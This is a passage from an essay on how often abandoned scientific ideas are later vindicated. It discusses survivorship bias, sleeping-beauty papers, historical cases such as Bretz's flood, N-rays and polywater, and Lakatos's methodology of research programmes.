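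Papert, who was one of the people involved, described the new version of the story while it was spreading. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retells it as a fairy tale about two sisters, one who builds models of the mind from artificial neurons and one who builds them from computer programs. The second sister wants all the money of Lord DARPA (ARPA's later name), so she sends Minsky and Papert to kill the first, with *Perceptrons* as their weapon. Like the huntsman in "Snow White", they bring back a pig's heart instead of hers, because their proofs concern only one simple class of networks. A few loyal researchers keep the first sister alive until the world admires her again.

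Papert admits to "some hostility" behind the book, and says he and Minsky thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort. But he says their main aim was to find out which tasks perceptrons do well, and that more than half the book reports what they can do. He blames AI researchers for wanting a single verdict on each kind of machine, which led them to treat a study of its limits as a reason to abandon it. This defence is partly fair, although the book also dismissed networks with several layers. The fairy tale is less accurate, because two of the three main groups had already left the field.

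Papert's explanation of the revival is also partial. He rejected the view that faster computers had made it possible, because the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He attributed the revival instead to the glamour of supercomputers and brain science and to a fashion for holistic thinking. He was right about the computing power, but he gave the new learning algorithms little credit, and he warned that networks that worked on toy problems would scale badly. The ImageNet result of 2012 contradicted that warning. If he had been right about scaling, historians might now describe the 1980s revival as a passing fashion and *Perceptrons* as far-sighted.

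### Whether anyone can pick out the good parts in advance

Philosophers have a related dispute about theories that succeeded and were later replaced. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably at least approximately true, since their success would otherwise be hard to explain. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful but false theories, including the theory of the ether, a substance supposed to fill space and carry light waves. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered that a theory's success supports only the parts responsible for that success, and that those parts tend to remain in later theories. Psillos counts a hypothesis as essential to a prediction if the rest of the theory cannot yield the prediction alone and no other available hypothesis can take its place.

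The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that this helps only if scientists can identify the essential parts while a theory is still in use. He shows that leading scientists have got this wrong:

- Psillos holds that light needed a carrier, but that the carrier did not have to be a mechanical substance. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of electromagnetism, insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in a material substance on the way.
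- The biologist August Weismann argued that cells in different parts of the body must receive different hereditary material, since they have different properties. He called the conclusion "inevitable". In fact almost all of them carry the same DNA and use different parts of it.
- Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid that pushes the particles of a body apart. Physicists now explain heat by the motion of the particles themselves.

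Stanford also rejects the simpler rule that equations survive. Francis Galton's law of inheritance attributed half of a person's hereditary material to the two parents, a quarter to the four grandparents, an eighth to the great-grandparents, and so on. The formula still predicts some averages in a population, but geneticists don't regard those fractions as a basic feature of inheritance.

In 2006 Stanford added that the realists' evidence is partly circular. They use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two answers are almost certain to agree. Psillos replies in *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that scientists can identify the source of a success independently. He says Einstein accepted that Newton's law of attraction explained most of the slow rotation of Mercury's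 orbit, and required his own theory to reproduce that law as a special case. This shows that the two judgements can be made separately. But Einstein already knew where Newton's theory failed, and supporters of an idea that is still in use or newly dropped usually lack that knowledge.

Even with hindsight, experts can disagree about whether a successful result depended on a false belief. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the most work an engine can get from heat. He believed, wrongly, that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. Psillos argues that Carnot's result did not depend on this belief. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, argues that it did, because the belief led Carnot to describe an engine as passing heat from a hot body to a cold one. Without that description, Norton says, Carnot could not have started his analysis. Norton is a modest realist,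 but he agrees with Stanford that nobody can reliably identify the lasting part of a theory except in retrospect.

All this makes it harder to tell which part of a dropped idea is worth reviving. Stanford's examples are theories with many successes, which scientists could trace to particular assumptions. A dropped idea usually has fewer successes to trace. A funder in the 1960s who backed only the all-or-nothing units and guaranteed learning rule that neural network researchers then favoured would have missed backpropagation.

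Stanford's examples don't show how often such judgements fail, and some succeed. Before 1900 de Vries kept Darwin's idea that separate particles carry hereditary traits, but dropped his idea that the body sends these particles to the germ cells, because the evidence did not support it. Geneticists later made much the same choice. But de Vries judged his own work less well. He thought his theory that new species arise by sudden mutation mattered far more than the Mendelian ratios, and in 1901 he told the English biologist William Bateson that "Mendelism is an exception to the general rule of crossing". Geneticists built their science on the ratios and gave up most of his theory.

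### A test for claims of vindication

Someone who hears that an idea has been vindicated can check the claim in four steps:

1. Find a statement of the idea that its supporters wrote before the field dropped it. Later summaries often leave out the parts that failed.
2. Separate the claim, mechanism, method and question, and note which of them the critics rejected. Ignore anything that both sides accepted.
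3. Check whether later evidence supports each rejected part as its supporters stated it, or only a weaker version. Wegener's claim that the continents moved apart passes. Lamarck's claim about acquired changes survives only in a much weaker form.
4. Find out which parts the supporters considered essential. If the part that survived was one they thought secondary, as de Vries thought the ratios were, then the idea contained something valuable, but giving its supporters more money might not have brought it out any sooner.

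## Survivorship bias in stories of vindicated outsiders

Stories of vindicated outsiders can mislead even when they are accurate, because people seldom tell the stories of outsiders who were wrong. Supporters of rejected ideas often use them in an argument known as the Galileo gambit:

1. Experts rejected many ideas that turned out to be great.
2. Experts reject this idea.
3. Therefore this idea may well be great.

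*The Galileo Gambit* (2005) points out that Galileo is a poor example because the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted him. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physicist's blog post, argues that scientists almost never ridicule an idea for years and then accept it, and suggests continental drift as perhaps the only modern case.

Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one new idea in ten is good, and experts reject 30 per cent of the good ideas and 90 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 new ideas, they reject 30 good ones and 810 bad ones. Those 30 serious mistakes are enough to fill a book, but a rejected idea has less than a 4 per cent chance of being good, compared with 10 per cent before the experts looked at it. Rejection would count in an idea's favour only if experts rejected good ideas more often than bad ones.

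Supporters of a rejected idea may mean only that it could be great. Almost any idea could be, so this gives no reason to work on theirs.

### How fame distorts the count

Suppose scientists have dropped 1,000 ideas and later evidence vindicates ten of them. Nine of the ten become famous. Failures are less memorable, so only about 20 of the other 990, or 2 per cent, become famous.

| | Vindicated | Not vindicated | Share vindicated |
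|---|---|---|---|
| All dropped ideas | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Famous ones | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| Forgotten ones | 1 | about 970 | 0.1% |

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that succeeded or lasted and so remained visible. Someone who knew every famous case accurately would think that nearly a third of dropped ideas come back, when the true figure is one in a hundred. A vindicated idea is 45 times as likely as a failure to become famous (90 per cent against 2 per cent), so the odds of vindication among famous cases are 45:99 rather than 1:99, a probability of about 31 per cent.

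The size of the error depends on how well people remember failures. If only five of the failures were famous, vindicated ideas would make up 64 per cent of the famous cases, although the ideas would be no better. Lists of vindicated mavericks leave out the failures altogether. A few people have compiled the opposite kind of list. *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists*, for example, collects beliefs that eminent scientists held against the opinion of their contemporaries and that never caught on.

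### Checking a popular list

Many of the success stories are also inaccurate. In 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list of ridiculed scientists and published his findings in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The scores below give one point to each story he accepted and half a point to each he partly accepted.

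| Name and subject | What Alexander found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius, charged atoms in solutions | His examiners had doubts, but leading chemists wanted to work with him | 0 |
| Hannes Alfvén, electrically charged gases in space | Others ignored his ideas for thirty years | 1 |
| John Logie Baird, television | No evidence that scientists called him a swindler | 0 |
| Robert Bakker, warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor at Yale | 0 |
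| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, the transistor | The list itself admits that nobody ridiculed them | 0 |
| J Harlen Bretz, a giant ice-age flood | Geologists scorned him for decades | 1 |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, collapsing stars | Arthur Eddington attacked him, but other leading physicists quietly agreed with him | ½ |
| Ernst Chladni, meteorites | Scientists largely accepted his theory within ten years | ½ |
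| Francis Crick and James Watson, DNA | The list itself admits that nobody ridiculed them | 0 |
| Christian Doppler, waves from moving sources | Others confirmed the effect within a few years | 0 |

The total is three out of ten, which Alexander described as a third. Most of the others faced doubt only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority that shared their view.

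Alexander relied partly on short online biographies, so his verdicts need checking too. Bretz's case holds up best. In 1923 he proposed that an enormous flood had carved the Channeled Scabland, a maze of dry canyons in eastern Washington. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) describes a 1927 meeting at which government geologists presented prepared criticisms one after another. One of the main critics, William Alden, had never visited the area.

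Some of the criticism was sound. Bretz had suggested that a sudden warm spell or a volcano under the ice sheet had released the water, and James Gilluly calculated that neither could have released it fast enough. By 1928 Bretz had settled on another source, an ice-dammed lake in Montana called Lake Missoula. Joseph Pardee, the geologist who had documented the lake, had suggested it to him in 1925. The lake held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water, enough to supply Bretz's estimated flow of 160 cubic kilometres a day for about twelve days. In 1940 Pardee described gravel ripples up to 15 metres high on the old lake bed, which showed that the lake had emptied suddenly.

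The list puts Bretz's complete vindication in the 1950s, but Baker's *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)* dates general acceptance to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Bretz therefore waited more than forty years, but he was not an outcast. When he published the flood hypothesis, he had a permanent post at the University of Chicago and sat on the editorial board of the journal that printed it. He also had allies, including Pardee and Aaron Waters of Yale.

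Alfvén's case is weaker. In 1942 he showed that a disturbance in an electrically conducting fluid can travel as a wave along magnetic field lines. *75th Anniversary of 'Existence of Electromagnetic-Hydrodynamic Waves'* (Russell, 2017) quotes Alfvén's recollection that colleagues wrote to him calling this nonsense, because James Clerk Maxwell would have described such waves if they existed. In 1948 Enrico Fermi heard Alfvén explain the waves and agreed that they could exist. A laboratory experiment demonstrated them in 1949, and they were in introductory textbooks by the early 1960s. Physicists therefore began to take the waves seriously after about seven years rather than thirty.

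Alfvén was also wrong about some things, so half a point seems fairer than a full one. He introduced the waves as part of a theory of sunspots that *History of Solar Magnetic Fields since George Ellery Hale* (2015) calls incorrect. The list credits him with the much broader idea that such gases matter as much as gravity in galaxies, which few astronomers accept. He did have grounds for complaint. According to a passage quoted by Science Frontiers, the historian Stephen Brush found that successful predictions did almost nothing to win acceptance for Alfvén's theories. Brush later examined the reception of seven of Alfvén's contributions in *Alfven´s programme in solar system physics* (1992).

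Arrhenius and Doppler are two of the names that failed. Arrhenius's examiners at Uppsala gave his thesis a poor grade in 1884, but he was not a rejected outsider, because within months Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists in Europe, travelled to Sweden to try to recruit him. Arrhenius became a professor about ten years later and won a Nobel Prize in 1903.

Doppler's case is closer, and he perhaps half qualifies as a vindicated outsider. In 1842 he predicted that the pitch of a sound and the colour of light change when the source moves. The Dutch scientist Buys Ballot confirmed the effect for sound in 1845, using trumpeters on a train. But the opposition the list describes was real. The mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked the theory at the Vienna academy in 1852, and Doppler had invited criticism by wrongly claiming that motion explains why stars have different colours.

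Chandrasekhar's half point may be too generous. A Slate Star Codex reader objected that Eddington had attacked Chandrasekhar's calculation of the maximum mass of a white dwarf (a small, dense star), not a theory of black holes, as stated in the list. Without that half point, and with the changes for Alfvén and Doppler, the total falls to two and a half. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, but most of these stories are clearly exaggerated.

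The engineer William Beaty, who compiled the list, posted a reply to Alexander. In a later editorial, Beaty (2024) wrote that legitimate researchers at the frontiers of science are a minority beside a large population of "True Believers", and that no method exists for separating them. This position is much more modest than the Galileo gambit. If nobody can tell the two groups apart and the believers far outnumber the researchers, a rejected idea chosen at random is probably wrong.

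### Two ideas that stayed dead

Having defenders does not make a rejected idea likely to return. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation he called N-rays. His evidence was that they made a faint spark or glowing screen look slightly brighter in a dark room. Over the next three years about 100 scientists and doctors published some 300 papers on N-rays, and some reported that the human body gave them off.

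Several leading physicists elsewhere saw nothing, and in September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and read off the positions of the bright lines. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. Blondlot went on reporting the lines in the same places, though there could be no spectrum without the prism. Wood published the result in *Nature* that month, and interest outside France collapsed. Blondlot honestly saw what he expected to see, which is easy when the signal is a barely visible change in brightness.

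Polywater lasted longer. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensed in very narrow glass tubes was unusually thick. Boris Deryagin, a leading physical chemist in Moscow, took over the work and reported that the liquid also froze at a lower temperature than ordinary water and boiled at a higher one. In 1969 American chemists measured which infrared wavelengths it absorbed, found no match among known substances, and proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer. Laboratories in several countries then began studying it.

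Sceptics suspected impurities, but the tubes held so little liquid that it was hard to analyse. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories found large amounts of sodium and other contaminants in his samples. In 1971 he reported that the infrared absorption of his own sweat closely resembled that of polywater. In 1973 Deryagin accepted that impurities explained the strange properties.

For several years N-rays and polywater each had more active supporters than Bretz's flood did. Supporters of Bretz and of polywater could have complained just as sincerely that their critics were closed-minded. But further measurements of the Scabland kept revealing features that a flood would explain, whereas the evidence for N-rays and polywater disappeared under better controls.

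N-rays and polywater are among the few failed ideas that people remember, largely because each story has a satisfying ending. People simply stop working on most failed ideas, though some rejected ones, such as cold fusion, keep a small following for decades.

### Good ideas that nobody revived

A second bias works in the opposite direction. If a community drops a good idea and nobody goes back to it, the idea looks like any other failure. Nobody writes its history, so the record omits the community's worst mistakes.

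Nobody can name a good idea that is still lost, but some known ideas were nearly lost. A few months before Bretz first presented his Scabland work in 1922, Alden, Pardee's superior, warned against "premature publication" of Pardee's findings in the same area. Bretz suspected that Pardee had already been considering a flood. Pardee submitted his full paper on the draining of Lake Missoula only after he retired in 1941, when it no longer needed Alden's review. If he had died before retiring, geologists might have waited longer for some of their best evidence of a flood.

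The Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland proposed in 1908 that electric currents flow along the Earth's magnetic field and cause the northern lights. Most physicists ignored this during his lifetime and for decades afterwards, until it was proved correct in 1967, according to Russell. Birkeland fits the story of the vindicated outsider better than Alfvén does, and people know of him partly because Alfvén championed his ideas.

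Experts often neglect an idea without ridiculing it. In Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Alexander suggested that they often greet the more sensible contrarians with something close to boredom. He described a very small 1996 study in which choline, a nutrient, seemed to work very well against a hard-to-treat form of bipolar disorder. Other papers had cited the study 110 times by 2015, but he could find no follow-up. The treatment may well be useless, since small studies often give false positives. But if it does work, patients have gone without it because nobody was responsible for checking.

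Different people often find the same thing, which is one reason to think that few good ideas are lost for good. Another scientist rediscovered Doppler's effect in 1848, and Vine and Matthews published the same explanation of the magnetic stripes as Morley within months of his rejections. But this evidence has the same survivorship bias, because nobody can count the ideas that were never rediscovered.

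Estimates of how quickly science corrects itself have this problem too. Alexander put the usual delay before recognition at about ten years, and very rarely as long as thirty. He took those figures from people who did win recognition, so they could not yet include an idea that needs 150 years. A community that never reconsidered the ideas it dropped would have no vindicated outsiders and would seem to have made no mistakes. Many vindications may therefore reflect either poor initial judgement or a willingness to reconsider. Alexander saw part of the difficulty and admitted that his defence of scientific consensus risked being impossible to disprove.

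### Why the two biases do not cancel

One bias makes dropped ideas look better than they are and the other makes them look worse, but a historian can't tell from the vindicated cases whether the two roughly balance. In the invented example, suppose that 40 of the 990 ideas that never came back were good. Then 50 of the 1,000 dropped ideas were good, and the community recovered only ten of them. A historian would find ten vindicated ideas, nine of them famous, and would find the same if the number of lost good ideas were 0 or 300. The famous cases suggest that 31 per cent of dropped ideas are good, which would be correct only if 300 good ideas had been lost.

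The two biases also need different remedies. A historian can correct for fame by listing every idea a field dropped in some period, including the obscure ones, and counting how many came back. In the example, this would change the estimate from 31 per cent to the true rate, 1 per cent. But counting would not reveal the 40 lost ideas, because a good idea that nobody works on leaves the same record as a bad one. To estimate their number, someone would have to choose dropped ideas at random and pay people to work on them again.

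Knowing why work stopped helps somewhat in judging a particular case. Wood tested directly whether N-rays existed, so the long absence of research on them is no cause for concern. Nobody had run a comparable test on choline by 2015, so the lack of further work was hardly evidence against it.

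## How often dropped ideas come back

Nobody has measured what share of abandoned ideas are later vindicated. Existing counts cover other things, such as papers that few people cited at first, theoretical entities in reference books, and software projects that restarted. Their results range from less than one in 10,000 to almost one in four.

### Papers that few people cited at first

Most of the figures come from citation records. A sleeping beauty is a paper that other authors hardly cite for years and then cite heavily. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) looked for such papers among the roughly 450,000 in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index. They found 60, or 1.3 in 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research attracts plenty of citations within three to five years.

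*Better Late Than Never?*, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, gives more detail on the two thresholds that determine the count. Each of the 60 papers had at most one citation in its first three years, but by 2000 it had at least 50, and at least ten times the average for its journal. Only 16 papers qualified under a longer quiet period, with at most two citations in five years. Glänzel and Garfield describe all 60 as neglected for five years, but this seems to be a mistake, since 60 is the three-year figure.

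The term "sleeping beauty" comes from van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), which looked for papers that were rarely cited for years and then cited much more often. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 (about 0.005 per cent) received at most ten citations in their first ten years and then more than 20 in the next four. With looser thresholds, van Raan found 100 to 1,000 cases a year, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) gives his rate as about 0.01 per cent, the bottom of that range.

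These shares are low partly because the denominator includes papers that scientists cited from the start. Counting only neglected papers gives a better estimate of the chance that a neglected paper recovers. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) does this for medicine, and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) does it for physics. In the table, a paper counts as asleep if it averaged at most one citation a year, and as awakened if it then averaged at least five a year over five years in medicine or ten years in physics.

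| | Papers that slept | Papers that woke | Woke per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, after 5 years | 4,286,654 | 5,247 | 12 |
| Physics, after 5 years | 1,522,091 | 1,801 | 12 |
| Physics, after 10 years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 4 |
| Physics, after 10 years with no citations at all | 330,189 | 3 | 0.1 |

Of papers neglected for five years, roughly one in 800 recovers. In physics, the chance falls to about one in 2,700 after ten years.

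Van Raan's 2004 data show the same decline. The number of sleeping beauties is roughly proportional to *s*⁻²·⁷, where *s* is the length of the sleep, so doubling the sleep divides the number by about 6.5. Requiring twice as many citations after waking divides the number by nearly 100.

This doesn't necessarily mean that a particular paper's prospects get worse with time. If scientists find the most useful neglected papers first, the ones still neglected after ten years will be less useful on average than those still neglected after five.

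### The beauty coefficient

A small change in the rules can decide whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition. Mir and Ausloos tested Garfield's 1980 paper on the subject, which other authors cited ten times in its first 25 years and then 20 times between 2007 and 2010. They classed it as a sleeping beauty under van Raan's criteria, although the lowest band he counted in 2004 started at 21 citations. The paper fails Garfield's own test, which allows at most ten citations in the first ten years, including self-citations, because Garfield had cited it 16 times by 1990.

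Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient *B*. Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations a paper receives *t* years after publication, and let *m* be the year in which this number peaks. A straight line from the first year's citations to the peak has the height

ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t*/*m*

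The coefficient adds up how far the paper fell short of this line in each year up to the peak, with each shortfall divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none:

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *m*

If a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, counting the first year as year 0, they peak in year 4, and a straight line from the first year to the peak rises by 2.5 citations a year.

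| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 15. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0, and one that becomes popular early can score below 0.

A high score can reflect either a long wait or a large burst of citations. If a paper has no citations before its peak year, the formula simplifies to *B* = *c*ₘ(*m* − 1)/2. A paper that peaks at 100 citations four years after publication scores 150, the same as one that peaks at 10 citations after 31 years.

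Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers from the sciences and social sciences. Most scores were low and a few were very high, with no natural cut-off between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions had the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

Works in Progress infers that sleeping beauties are at least 100 times as common as van Raan thought, which would make them 1 per cent of papers or more. But delayed recognition falls on a continuous spectrum, so the rate depends on the chosen cut-off. Ke and colleagues examined the top 1 per cent separately, but that group would contain 1 per cent of papers however rare long sleeps were. It starts at a score of about 33, low enough to include a paper with no citations for eight years and ten in the ninth, which scores 35. They also left out papers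 that nobody had ever cited, which made up more than a third of the database and should be included in any estimate of how often neglected work recovers.

Some awakenings may be luck, because a few papers will wake by chance if citations arrive at random (Burrell, 2005, *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*). Ke and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by shuffling the citations among physics papers while keeping each paper's total the same. The highest score after shuffling was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, so this kind of chance could produce the mild cases but not the extreme ones.

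### A neglected paper is not an abandoned programme

Most sleeping beauties, papers that go largely uncited for years before attracting attention, were never abandoned, because no community had worked on their ideas. In 1980, for example, two Japanese researchers explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride gives off yellow light. Nobody tried their explanation and then gave it up. Their paper had only two citations until 1992, then received 20 to 30 a year once the subject became popular.

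Conversely, an abandoned programme can consist of well-known papers. Geologists argued about Wegener's theory during the decades they rejected it, and a critic's citation counts as much as a supporter's. A programme can also be revived by new papers that don't cite the old ones. A search for sleeping beauties could therefore miss many of the cases that matter most here.

Neglected papers didn't usually come from outcasts either. Glänzel and colleagues looked up the other work of the scientists behind 15 of the 60 papers from 1980. Almost all of those scientists' other highly cited papers had attracted citations at the normal speed.

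A burst of citations also doesn't show that an idea was right. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned quantum mechanics ranks fourteenth on Ke's list. Physicists argued about it from the start, but its citations rose sharply only after experiments in the 1980s had produced evidence against the "hidden variables" that Einstein favoured. Works in Progress also describes papers that only appear to have been neglected. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components, a way of summarising many variables with a few, began to rise sharply in 2002, but by then every basic statistics course taught the method.

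When a neglected paper does start to attract citations, they often come from other disciplines. This was true of at least three quarters of the citations for about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores. For instance, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular without chemists needing to change their minds about it, because it was useful for making graphene, which physicists had only recently isolated.

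### Counting fields and theoretical entities

Counting whole fields comes closer to counting research programmes. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, traced 175 fields through about 1.5 million preprints. They measured each field's share of the year's papers, which is sensible because the total doubled every six years, so a field could publish more papers while its share fell. They fitted a single curve of rise and fall to 72 of the fields. But they had excluded every field with more than one peak, including any that declined and came back, so the curve can't show how often fields come back.

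*The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a database of mathematical publications that could help find ideas that were dropped and later revived. Its example topics, probability and logic, are too broad for this purpose, since mathematicians have never abandoned either. But the database also contains keywords, which could identify narrower topics that declined and revived.

Some philosophers argue from lists like Laudan's that most past theories were abandoned and that today's probably will be too. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, objects that Laudan chose his examples instead of sampling them. Mizrahi searched dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. Each named a posit, something a theory says exists, such as an electron.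 By Mizrahi's count, scientists accept 32 of the 40, have abandoned three and still debate five.

Random sampling is better than picking examples, but the result shows only how many posits scientists accept now. It can't show how many dropped ones returned, because a posit that scientists dropped and later took up again would count as accepted.

Some of the coding is also doubtful. Mizrahi lists "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that can move within the genome, as debated, but biologists have accepted them for decades, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Mizrahi also lists "epigenesis" as abandoned, though biologists now accept the eighteenth-century version's claim that an embryo's organs form gradually instead of being present in miniature from the start.

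Even with perfect coding, 40 entries are few. Three abandoned posits out of 40 is 7.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20 per cent. (The formula for this interval comes from a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson, which is tenth on Ke's list of sleeping beauties.)

The choice of source matters more. A dictionary of chemistry mostly defines terms that chemists still use, so it includes "atom" and "oxidation" but leaves out thousands of failed proposals. Mizrahi replies that these books do cover discarded ideas such as phlogiston and caloric, and says both turned up in the sample, although neither is in the published list of 40. In any case, these are two of the most famous failures in science, and reference books have the same survivorship bias as other records of famous cases.

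### Registers of dropped projects

A complete register of dropped projects would avoid that bias. Drug development seems a promising place to look for one, because companies often announce that they have stopped work on a drug. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* describes a database of heart, kidney and metabolic drugs that companies dropped between 2011 and 2022. Its compilers relied mainly on company reports, so they missed most drugs that failed before human trials. They could find no reason why companies dropped 52 of the 92 drugs. A revival rate from such a list would apply only to drugs that had got unusually far, and would often mix drugs that had failed with drugs that no longer suited the company's plans.

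Scientific software projects are recorded more fully, and one study reports how many restarted. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) started with 18,247 open-source projects, of which 12,570 counted as abandoned in 2023 under a rule based on six months without changes to the code. Of these, 2,984 (24 per cent) showed later activity.

That figure greatly overstates how often abandoned projects recover. Students examined 750 of the 2,984 in detail, choosing the better-known ones because they left more evidence:

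- 27.9 per cent had a lasting recovery, with more than 100 later changes and continuing work.
- 31.6 per cent revived and then declined again.
- 11.5 per cent had only automatic updates or a burst of five changes or fewer.

Most of the others recovered weakly or not at all. About 13 per cent of the 750 had never really stopped. Among the lasting recoveries, the median gap was three months, although the rule was supposed to require six. Only 36 projects, or 4.8 per cent, fitted the study's description of a project that returned after a very long silence.

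The cutoff for calling a project abandoned is also arbitrary. With a limit of one month without changes, 18,030 projects would count as abandoned, but with a limit of three years only 8,010 would. As with the drugs, the reason for stopping was often missing, and the students could not work it out for just over half of the paused projects. When they could, the most common reason was that the software had reached a planned stage and its developers had no immediate need to change it. Pausing after a success has little in common with giving up on an idea. Restarting a program also does not vindicate it, since nobody had judged it false.

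### A study that would measure the right quantity

Historians could measure the share of abandoned ideas that return in a field with good records:

1. List the lines of research that were active in the field between 1950 and 1980, using conference programmes, grant records and review articles from those years. Later textbooks leave out too many failures.
2. Fix a definition of abandonment before looking at what happened next. For example, a line of research could count as abandoned if its share of the field's papers fell by 80 per cent from its peak and stayed that low for ten years. Repeat the count with other thresholds to see how much the answer changes.
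3. Draw 400 abandoned lines at random. From documents of the time, record what the supporters claimed, how they thought it worked and why people stopped.
4. Ask specialists to judge, from the evidence available 40 years after the abandonment, whether each claim was right, partly right, wrong or still untested. Neither citations nor renewed activity should count as evidence.
5. Have two specialists judge each case separately and publish how often they agree. In the software study, pairs of students at first agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether a project had recovered.
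6. Report the results separately for ideas that failed a test, ideas that met a technical obstacle and ideas that lost their funding.

Following every idea for 40 years gives each the same time to return, though it would miss any that took longer. If 20 of the 400 claims turned out to be right, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. The intervals for the separate groups would be wider.

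To estimate how many good ideas this count missed, a funder could reopen 40 of the remaining 380 projects, chosen at random. If two of the 40 proved sound, about 19 of the 380 probably would, and the field would have lost nearly as many good ideas as it recovered. But two successes in 40 are also compatible with anywhere from about 5 to 63 lost ideas. To narrow that range, the funder would have to reopen many more dropped projects, most of which would fail again.

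## Whether Lakatos's methodology can say when to abandon a programme

Without a reliable base rate, a field considering whether to drop an idea can still look at the idea's own record. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, developed a method for judging such records. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978) collects his main papers about it. The method is to check whether a line of research keeps making predictions that turn out to be true, or only explains its failures afterwards. His friend and fellow philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can use the result to decide when to abandon the research.

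### The parts of a research programme

A scientist can nearly always save a theory from a bad result by changing some other assumption. If a planet strays from its predicted path, the fault may lie in the theory of gravity, in the telescope or in an unseen body nearby. Even the best theories conflict with some results at any time, so Lakatos thought it made little sense to drop a theory for that reason alone. He judged series of theories instead, and called a series a research programme if its theories share a core and a plan for developing it.

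The *hard core* consists of the claims that supporters refuse to change. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The *protective belt* consists of the other assumptions needed to make a prediction, such as the number of planets and the way air bends light. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that when a prediction fails, supporters change the belt and leave the core alone. The *positive heuristic* is their plan for improving the belt, which they have at least in outline before the failures occur.

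Lakatos thought Newton's work on the planets followed such a plan. Newton began with a single, point-sized planet moving around a fixed sun. His own laws ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies a size, made them spin, and let the planets attract one another. He must have known that each early model was false. Their failures did not count against his laws, because he also knew roughly what would replace them.

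Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos and a Theory of Rationality*, accepts the philosopher Alan Musgrave's objection that Newtonians did not simply decide to put the law of gravitation beyond question, and suggests that they had a reason to keep it. Light from a lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so it weakens in proportion, and Newtonians understood gravity in the same way. A different formula would have left them with no explanation. If Allan is right, supporters can defend a hard core with arguments, and critics can attack those arguments without waiting for the programme's predictions to fail.

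A programme makes theoretical progress when a change to its protective belt predicts a new fact, and empirical progress when observers confirm some of these predictions. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then. He called a programme progressive if it met both conditions and degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit facts that they or a rival had already found. For example, astronomers who explain a planet's departure from its predicted orbit by an unseen neighbour make theoretical progress if they calculate where the neighbour should be. They make empirical progress if someone finds it there, as happened with Neptune in 1846. If they say only that something unknown must be pulling the planet, the programme is degenerating. Lakatos also gave little credit for successful predictions that came from a patchwork of unconnected assumptions,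 because they did not come from the programme's plan.

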